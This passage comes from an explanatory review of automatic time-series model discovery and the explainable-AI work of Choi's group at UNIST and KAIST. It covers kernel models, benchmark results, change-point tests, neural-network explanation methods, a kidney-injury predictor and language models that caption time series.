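For oil and the dollar index, the curves of the first shared component move in opposite directions. Tong and Choi write that their model can recognize this inverse correlation, but readers have to find it themselves in the plot. The generated sentences do not mention it because, as in RKL, direction does not affect the choice of kernels.

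### Forecasts and brain recordings

Tong and Choi trained each method on the first 90% of every series and tested it on the last 10%, running each method five times. Besides the four series above, they used the stocks, house prices and currencies from 2016. They compared the LKM with ABCD, SRKL (under the name R-ABCD) and four models in which series share curves. The table shows the RMSE, with the best of those four models in the last column.

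| Data | ABCD | SRKL | LKM | Best curve-sharing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 stocks | 8.37 | 4.88 | 4.58 | 5.48 |
| House prices in 6 cities | 7.98 | 3.17 | 4.37 | 8.15 |
| 4 currencies | 325.58 | 208.32 | 133.00 | 174.71 |
| Gold, oil, NASDAQ, dollar | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The mixed set in the last row is the most relevant test of partial sharing. SRKL, which imposes a common kernel on all four series, had a larger error there than separate ABCD models, and the LKM had a smaller error than either. On house prices, where a common kernel is more plausible, SRKL's error was 27% lower than the LKM's. The LKM's error was 6% lower than SRKL's on the stocks and 36% lower on the currencies, though the currency figure mostly reflects the rupiah.

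Tong and Choi also measured how much probability each method gave to the values that occurred, using the mean negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better. On the mixed set, the LKM scored 1.90, worse than the 1.43 of the linear model of coregionalization, which builds each series as a weighted sum of shared curves. The linear model's RMSE was higher than the LKM's, however, at 1.01. On the currencies, the LKM and SRKL scored almost the same, at 3.61 and 3.62. As in 2016, each data set has only one test period, which is about 16 weeks for the mixed set.

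The abstract mentions better structure discovery and forecasts on five data sets, but there are no forecasts for the fifth, which consists of brain recordings (EEG) from epilepsy research. Tong and Choi took ten recordings from each of five groups: eyes open, eyes closed, two groups related to tumors, and seizures. Because the kernel search was too slow for 50 series, they fixed six candidate kernels in advance and learned only the parameters and $Z$.

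Tong and Choi then compared the groups by eye. The two tumor groups had similar patterns of switches, with fewer smooth components than the others. Recordings with eyes open or closed varied rapidly, and seizure recordings lacked a slow periodic component. These observations may be right, but Tong and Choi did not report testing how well a row of six switches predicts the group, which they could have done because every recording was labeled.

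### Events that trigger further events

The same idea of building a model from describable parts also works for lists of events, such as earthquakes or sudden price jumps. A Hawkes process models events that make further events more likely. Its rate at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \phi(t - t_i),$$

where $\mu$ is a constant background rate and the $t_i$ are the times of past events. The function $\phi$ is the self-triggering kernel. It gives the extra rate that an event contributes after a certain delay, so it is a different kind of object from a GP's covariance kernel.

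Researchers usually choose the form of $\phi$ by hand. De Lima and Choi (2017) automate the choice in *Make Hawkes Processes Explainable by Decomposing Self-Triggering Kernels*, using four base kernels: an exponential that fades quickly, a power law that fades slowly, a pulse of constant height, and half a sine wave for periodic behavior. Their program first makes a rough estimate of $\phi$ from how event counts at different times vary together. It starts with the base kernel closest to this estimate, then tries adding or multiplying by each of the four. It also checks that the area under $\phi$ is less than 1, because otherwise each event would trigger at least one more on average and the event rate would never stabilize. If a model fitted directly by gradient descent has a higher likelihood, the program returns that model instead.

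Earthquakes were a useful test because seismologists have known since Omori's work in 1894 that aftershocks die away roughly as a power law. On 100 earthquake sequences from 1966 to 2015, the program chose a power law 97% of the time with a coarse grid of delays and 99% with a finer one.

The evidence from stocks is weaker. De Lima and Choi recorded an event whenever a share price moved by more than a threshold, and compared likelihoods on the last fifth of each sequence. Their method beat the usual exponential kernel on 224 of 349 sequences, or 64%. But they used ten thresholds on the same prices, so many of the sequences overlap. The exponential kernel's fitting also often got stuck at unusable parameters, so some of the wins reflect a failed optimization rather than a better kernel.

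### Confirming a change point

ABCD and RKL look for change points in a finished series, while Bayesian online change-point detection (BOCPD) looks for them as data arrive. With each new value, it updates the probability of every possible run length (the time since the last change). BOCPD usually assumes the same prior probability of a change at every step. If that probability or the kernel's parameters are badly set, the method can miss changes or raise false alarms.

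*Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point Detection in the Covariance Structure* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Choi's group, adds a statistical test that can confirm or reject a change. For each time $t$, the program takes a window of $m$ values on either side. It compares the likelihood of a single kernel for the whole window with that of two independent stretches, each with its own kernel. It then checks the ratio against two thresholds, one to limit false alarms and the other to limit missed changes. If the ratio passes both and the best split is at $t$, the program raises the prior chance of a change to $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small error level. If the ratio passes neither, the program lowers the chance to $\delta$. Otherwise, it uses the usual constant. The method needs $m$ later values before it can judge a given time, so it detects changes with a delay.

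Han and colleagues proved error bounds for their test, but the thresholds from the proof were too loose to be practical. They used empirical thresholds instead, so the proven bounds do not automatically apply to the experiments.

In 100 runs on synthetic data whose lengthscale changed twice, the test reduced the mean squared error of forecasts from 0.47 to 0.34. On daily snowfall in Whistler, Canada, the error fell from 9.43 to 6.34, but plain BOCPD gave a higher probability to the snowfall that occurred. The confirmatory method did best on both measures for the Nile's yearly low-water levels. On measurements from a borehole, it came second to BOCPD with an autoregressive GP, which predicts each value from earlier ones. For these real series, Han and colleagues scored the forecasts, not the dates of the detected changes, so the results are only indirect evidence that those changes are genuine.

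*Time Series Change Point Detection with Gaussian Processes* (Isupova, Kuzin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that needs no kernel for the period after the change. The test computes $\mathbf{y}^\top(K_0+\sigma_0^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$ for a window of $L$ values, where $K_0$ comes from the old kernel and the mean is zero. If nothing has changed, this number follows a chi-squared distribution with $L$ degrees of freedom, so an unusually high or low value signals a change. If the old parameters are known, the false-alarm rate is known exactly. Han and colleagues had already objected to an earlier version of this approach because, if the old kernel was wrong from the start, a surprising value does not prove that anything changed.

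### Computing cost and rival methods

The EEG experiment shows how quickly computing time becomes a limit. Kim and Teh sped up the kernel search on a single data set by using quick-to-compute lower and upper bounds on each likelihood, which give every kernel a range of possible BIC scores. For 9,568 measurements from a power plant, two levels of search took 2.6 hours at their fastest setting, compared with 94.7 hours for the original method.

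Choi's group later replaced the search altogether. In *Learning Compositional Sparse Gaussian Processes with a Shrinkage Prior* (2020), Tong, Tran and colleagues start with a weighted sum of 24 kernels and use a prior that pushes most of the weights towards zero. On small series this took less than half an hour, compared with 10–12 hours for the original search. The 24 kernels contain no change windows and no products of more than two base kernels, which makes some descriptions poorer. For the airline passenger data, the method found SE × PER where ABCD had found SE × PER × LIN, so its description of the yearly cycle omits the growing amplitude.

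Other researchers replaced the greedy search with Bayesian inference over programs. In *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (2019), Saad, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka generate short probabilistic programs for time series and tables. Saad and colleagues compared the 2023 sequential Monte Carlo method with nine baselines on 1,428 data sets, a much broader test than any by Choi's group.

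More recent systems use language models. In *Automated Model Discovery via Multi-modal & Multi-step Pipeline*, Lee, Nam and colleagues (2025) use one model to analyze the data and propose kernels, and another to score plots of the fit. They combine this score with BIC. On the airline data, their test error was 0.037, compared with 0.200 for the Automatic Statistician. Their experiments also include the plain baseline that an ICML reviewer requested in 2016. Averaged over seven standard series, the Automatic Statistician's test error was 0.302, only slightly better than the 0.312 of a GP with a single SE kernel and worse than the 0.283 of ARIMA, a classical forecasting method.

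In *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026) replace the fixed grammar with coding agents that write new kernels as programs, under rules that guarantee a valid covariance. On a set of optimization problems, this method beat a search restricted to combinations of standard kernels in 11 of 12 paired runs and reduced the prediction error by about 8%. The resulting kernels are short enough for a researcher who understands code to read and improve.

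### No tests with readers

None of the group's papers on these methods tested a report on readers. Tong and Choi cite cognitive studies in which people intuitively preferred compositional functions, which supports the choice of kernels but is not evidence that people understand the text. They also write that the pairwise reports are easy to understand for people without financial knowledge, but they give no results from such people. A good first test would be how readers interpret the word "share". A reader who learns that oil and the dollar index share a smooth function could easily conclude that they rise and fall together, although in these data they often moved in opposite directions.

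## How the work fed the center, and its research on explaining neural networks for time series

The 2016 paper on shared kernels appeared a year before UNIST opened its Explainable Artificial Intelligence Center on 25 September 2017, with Choi as director. Choi's research group, now the Statistical Artificial Intelligence Lab@KAIST, moved to KAIST's graduate school of AI in September 2019. The center followed in January 2020, according to the lab's announcement of a workshop later that year.

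### Funding and aims

The Ministry of Science and ICT has funded the center through two programs. Choi's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists 15.4 billion won (roughly $11 million) for July 2017 to December 2021 and 13 billion won (roughly $9 million) for April 2022 to December 2026.

In its account of the opening, UNIST gave a different figure for the research funding, 1.5 billion won plus 400 million from the city of Ulsan. A month earlier, R&D World's *UNIST Embarks on Developing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017) had reported 15 billion from the government and the same 400 million from the city. Those amounts add up to the 15.4 billion in the CV, so the 1.5 billion probably has a misplaced decimal point.

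KAIST also puts funding for the second program at 13 billion won, but Choi's 2025 keynote, *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gives the government's investment as 45 billion. The larger figure matches the budget planned for all explainability research from 2022 to 2026 in the Korean government's strategy for trustworthy AI, *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략* (2021). The center's 13 billion is presumably its share of that budget.

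From the start, the center aimed at medicine and finance, two fields where people want reasons before acting on a prediction. The 2017 announcement mentions diagnosis from medical records, stock prices, and forecasts of raw material prices for companies in Ulsan. In *Welcome to XAIC*, Choi describes the goal as combining explainable models with explanation techniques so that users can understand AI systems and trust them appropriately. ABCD's kernels are explainable models in this sense. Most of the center's later work on time series uses explanation techniques on neural networks that nobody can interpret directly.

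### What connects the center to the Automatic Statistician

The clearest link between the work and the center is the code for the 2016 paper, which the group released as "Automatic-Stock-Report" in OpenXAIProject, the center's open-source collection. The description of the software, Hwang, Tong and Choi's *Relational Automatic Statistician*, names the center's first government program and lists its partners: UNIST, KAIST, Korea University, Yonsei University and the company AItrics. The original research was already in print when the program's money arrived, so the program cannot have paid for it. The program did support the next step, since Tong and Choi acknowledge the center's grant, number 2017-0-01779, in their 2019 paper on the latent kernel model.

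Choi had a separate grant of 145 million won for a "Relational Automatic Statistician for Multivariate Time Series Analysis", which ran from March 2017 to February 2020. It began four months before the center's first program and was less than 1% as large.

In 2019 Choi received a commendation from the prime minister. According to the lab's news page, it was for research on the "relational automatic statistician" and industrial uses of deep learning for time series. Choi's CV describes the reason only as "contributions to build new AI technologies".

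Both lines of work involve finance, and Choi connected them in early public talks. One in October 2017, a few weeks after the center opened, was called "Exploiting Relations among Multiple Time Series Toward Explainable Artificial Intelligence". Another, for Bloomberg in March 2018, was about explainable AI for financial time series.

The Automatic Statistician was part of the center's early research, and the center's director presented it as a route to explainable AI. The 2016 paper may also have helped to win the government's funding, but the sources don't establish this, and the 2017 announcement doesn't mention the Automatic Statistician. The center's later methods are even harder to attribute to the Automatic Statistician. The lab was already analyzing steelmaking time series for POSCO in June 2016, and that work is at least as likely to have led to its interest in neural networks for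 time series.

The idea of automatically written reports returned in the second program, though it may not have come from ABCD. In its strategy, the government calls for technology that adds explanations "at the level of an expert report" to models whose developers had not considered explainability. Its example is an AI insurance adjuster that decides how to divide the blame for an accident and writes a report with its reasons. ABCD could write reports because its designers had restricted it to models with English descriptions, while the new program aims to produce reports without that restriction.

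### Explaining a network that is already trained

The parameters of a neural network for time series are weights, often many thousands of them, and no phrase table translates them into descriptions such as "a periodic function with linearly varying amplitude". Explaining the network therefore requires a post-hoc method.

Choi gave a tutorial on such methods at KDD, a data mining conference, in August 2020. According to the abstract of *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), their purpose is to find out what a network has learned, so that researchers can identify biases and failures and improve the model. They are also meant to give insight into the time series themselves, which had been the main purpose of ABCD's reports.

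Most of these methods came from research on images, where a viewer can recognize a highlighted patch as an ear or a wheel, but a highlighted stretch of accelerometer readings means little to most people. Some image methods also need data in which people have outlined and named the objects, and few time series have such labels.

In *Interpreting Deep Temporal Neural Networks by Selective Visualization of Internally Activated Nodes* (2020), Cho, Chang and colleagues set out to do without such labels. Their method, the clustered pattern of highly activated period (CPHAP), applies to convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network has several channels. Each channel slides a learned filter along the series and produces a value, called an activation, at every position, or node. A node depends only on a limited stretch of the input, its receptive field, which is longer in deeper layers. In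 one network that Cho and colleagues examined, receptive fields ranged from 15 to 91 time steps.

The method works as follows:

1. Run the training data through the network and record the activations of every channel. For channel $k$ in layer $j$, set a threshold $T_{j,k}$ that only 5% of its activations exceed.
2. For each input series, find the nodes above the threshold, $\{i : A_{j,k}[i] > T_{j,k}\}$, where $A_{j,k}[i]$ is the activation of node $i$.
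3. Trace these nodes back to their receptive fields. This gives the stretches of the series to which the channel responded most strongly.
4. Collect the stretches for a whole layer and sort them by shape into 64 groups. The sorting uses a self-organizing map, an 8 × 8 grid on which neighboring groups have similar shapes.
5. Average the stretches in each group to get a typical pattern, and compute their variance at each time step.
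6. For a new series, find the stretch that activates a channel, assign it to a group, and plot the group's pattern over it with a band for the variance.

A user can then see whether the new stretch resembles something common in the training data. A wide band means the group contains a mixture of shapes, so the average may not look like any real stretch.

One of the test data sets contains accelerometer recordings of eight simple hand gestures. In a network trained to tell the gestures apart, channel 10 of the second layer responded mostly to a W-shaped pattern that was frequent in gesture 6. Cho and colleagues matched channels to gestures by multiplying the number of times each pattern activated a channel by the number of times it occurred in recordings of a gesture. They concluded that these channels play a major role in recognizing the corresponding gestures. The counts don't show this,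 because the product would be the same even if the later layers ignored channel 10. Switching the channel off and checking whether the network still recognizes gesture 6 would be a more direct test.

Cho and colleagues did run a different test. They kept the stretches that CPHAP had selected, altered the rest of the series and measured how much the channel's activations changed. They compared this with keeping the same number of points chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs. The activations changed less with CPHAP in 13 of 15 comparisons. For example, when random noise replaced everything else, the change was 5.1% smaller than with LRP. But in six of the 13, the average advantage was smaller than its standard deviation. LRP did slightly better when zeros replaced everything else.

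The test's design also favors CPHAP. A node's receptive field contains every input value that can affect it, so keeping the whole field leaves the node's activation unchanged. LRP picks scattered points, which may not preserve the activation, so it is rather surprising that LRP came so close. Because the test measures activations inside the network, it doesn't show whether the selected stretches matter for the predicted gesture.

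A later method from the lab, prototypes of temporally activated patterns (PTAP), selects representative stretches. Chang (2024), who presented it in a seminar, had worked on the selection step in a master's thesis, *Prototype selection for interpreting decision-making of deep temporal neural networks*. A Gaussian kernel is the usual measure of similarity between stretches. It has the same formula as SE but uses the distance between stretches instead of the gap between dates. Chang found that it groups time series badly. One likely reason is that two identical bumps count as very different if one comes a few steps later. PTAP instead compares the features that the network computes from the stretches. This should make the groups more faithful to the network, though stretches with similar features may look quite different to a person.

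Both methods provide much less of an overview than ABCD. ABCD's report covers the entire model in a handful of sentences, while CPHAP produces up to 64 patterns for each layer, as pictures without words. However, CPHAP works on a network already trained for accuracy. The lab's own forecasting has also moved toward deep learning. Its list of 2025 papers includes a deep learning method for forecasting house prices, one of the subjects of the 2016 experiments.

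### Choosing among explanations

The Automatic Statistician does not appear in the text of Choi's 2025 keynote slides. The slides cover the history of looking inside neural networks, from Google's Deep Dream images of 2015 to recent work on the circuits of language models. The omission is weak evidence about the project's influence, since an hour-long talk leaves out a great deal, but it shows how far the center's focus had shifted.

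A main product of the second program is Plug and Play XAI, a platform for people who are not experts in explanation methods. The software identifies the type of model, recommends methods that apply to it, runs them and ranks the results. It ranks them by correctness (whether the explanation matches the model's behavior), continuity (whether similar inputs get similar explanations) and compactness. Users set how much each criterion counts, so two users could get different top-ranked explanations for the same prediction, and a compact explanation could rank above a more correct one. ABCD avoids this problem because its phrase table gives only one description for each kernel.

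### Predicting kidney injury

The most developed medical example in the keynote is a system that KAIST built with Seoul National University Bundang Hospital. It predicts whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within 48 hours. The inputs include blood tests and vital signs from the previous 48 hours, along with prescriptions, surgery, age and existing illnesses.

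Choi compared the system with two specialists, four physicians and five medical students. Recall is the share of actual cases that they predicted, and precision is the share of their warnings that were right. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the number of false alarms per 100 patients who developed the condition.

| Who predicted | Recall | Precision | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
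| Specialists | 32% | 47% | 36 |
| Physicians | 77% | 28% | 198 |
| Medical students | 60% | 33% | 122 |
| AI system | 71% | 38% | 116 |

The system came second on both measures. It found almost as many cases as the physicians did, with about 40% fewer false alarms. The specialists gave few false alarms but missed two thirds of the cases. There were only two specialists and no error bars, so their figures could reflect the caution of those two people.

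All these figures measure prediction. They would be exactly the same if the system gave no explanations, or wrong ones.

The explanations start with a ranking of the inputs. In Choi's example, creatinine (a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood) ranks first. Choi argues that a ranking alone is hard to interpret and proposes a "meta-explanation", which adds a clinical reason. Creatinine is important in the example because its values are abnormal, and vital signs are important because they changed sharply from the previous readings.

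This is closer to what a doctor would want to read, but the word "because" adds a claim that needs its own evidence. The network may rely heavily on creatinine for some reason other than the abnormal value, such as how often the staff ordered the test. One way to check would be to move the value into the normal range, leave everything else alone and see whether creatinine drops in the ranking.

In a KAIST master's thesis supervised by Choi, *Case study for the development of an acute kidney injury prediction model* (2024), Hyeha Im applied LRP to an earlier version of the predictor, a recurrent network, which reads a series step by step. Im examined individual patients, including some whom the network at first missed and who later showed signs of kidney injury. Such cases can show what a model has failed to learn, but they don't measure how often its explanations are right.

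A randomized trial could show whether the system helps patients. The registry entry for Seoul National University's *Prediction and Management of Acute Kidney Injury With Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes a planned trial of 1,438 hospital patients and lists it as not yet enrolling. Doctors would receive a daily prediction, with the ten factors that best explain it, for half of the patients and nothing for the rest. If the first group did better, the trial couldn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions without a third group whose doctors saw only the predictions.

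### Explanations for weather forecasters

The lab has also worked on neural networks that forecast the weather, with a 712-million-won grant from the National Institute of Meteorological Sciences for 2022 to 2024. In two papers accepted in 2025, Kim, Choi, Lee and Choi look for concepts inside such networks, meaning patterns a forecaster might recognize. They use examples to explain the concepts in one paper, and in the other they find concepts in high-resolution radar data without human labels.

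KAIST says the project based its explanations on experiments with users. The explanations in the Automatic Statistician papers were not based on such experiments. The lab is now building an AI agent to support forecasters in their daily work and reduce their workload.

### Language models that describe time series

Language models have meanwhile revived the original aim of describing a time series in English. Their wording is not fixed, but they often describe the data incorrectly. In *Decoupling Perception from Description*, Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026) point to errors in identifying trends, peaks and relations between series.

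They trace part of the problem to the training data. Time-MQA, a 2025 set of about 200,000 questions and answers, used a language model to read real series, so the model's mistakes could end up in the answers. ChatTS avoided this by generating artificial series with known properties. TimeOmni-1 relies on human annotators, who are expensive.

Feng and colleagues use ordinary code to choose statistics from a library of 169 and compute them from real time series. A language model only puts the results into words. The researchers then train CGTime, a fairly small model with 4 billion parameters, on these texts. In a later training stage, a program extracts the numbers from CGTime's answers and rewards the model for getting close to the computed values.

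CGTime had a fact score of 0.283 on held-out data with several series at a time, compared with 0.203 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.173 for GPT-4o-mini. Both GPT models are also small, so the comparison provides little evidence about how the largest models would do, especially if they can run code to compute the statistics.

CGTime can describe relations that the kernel reports miss, such as the opposite movements of oil and the dollar index, because its statistics include correlations and leads or lags between series. Feng and colleagues leave out causal links, which they say require assumptions beyond the data.

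ABCD's text has a firmer basis in other ways. Once trained, CGTime receives the series but not the computed statistics, so it can still state a wrong number. A reader can check ABCD's sentences against the kernel, and comparing the two reveals the extra line in the currency report. The sentences also describe a model that makes forecasts, so new data can test them in a way that it can't test a caption about past values. If ABCD reports a yearly cycle that isn't there, its forecasts will repeat the cycle and next year's data will be evidence against it.

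A program could give the fitted kernel to a language model and ask for a more readable report. The new wording could change the meaning, for example by turning "share a smooth function" into "rise and fall together".
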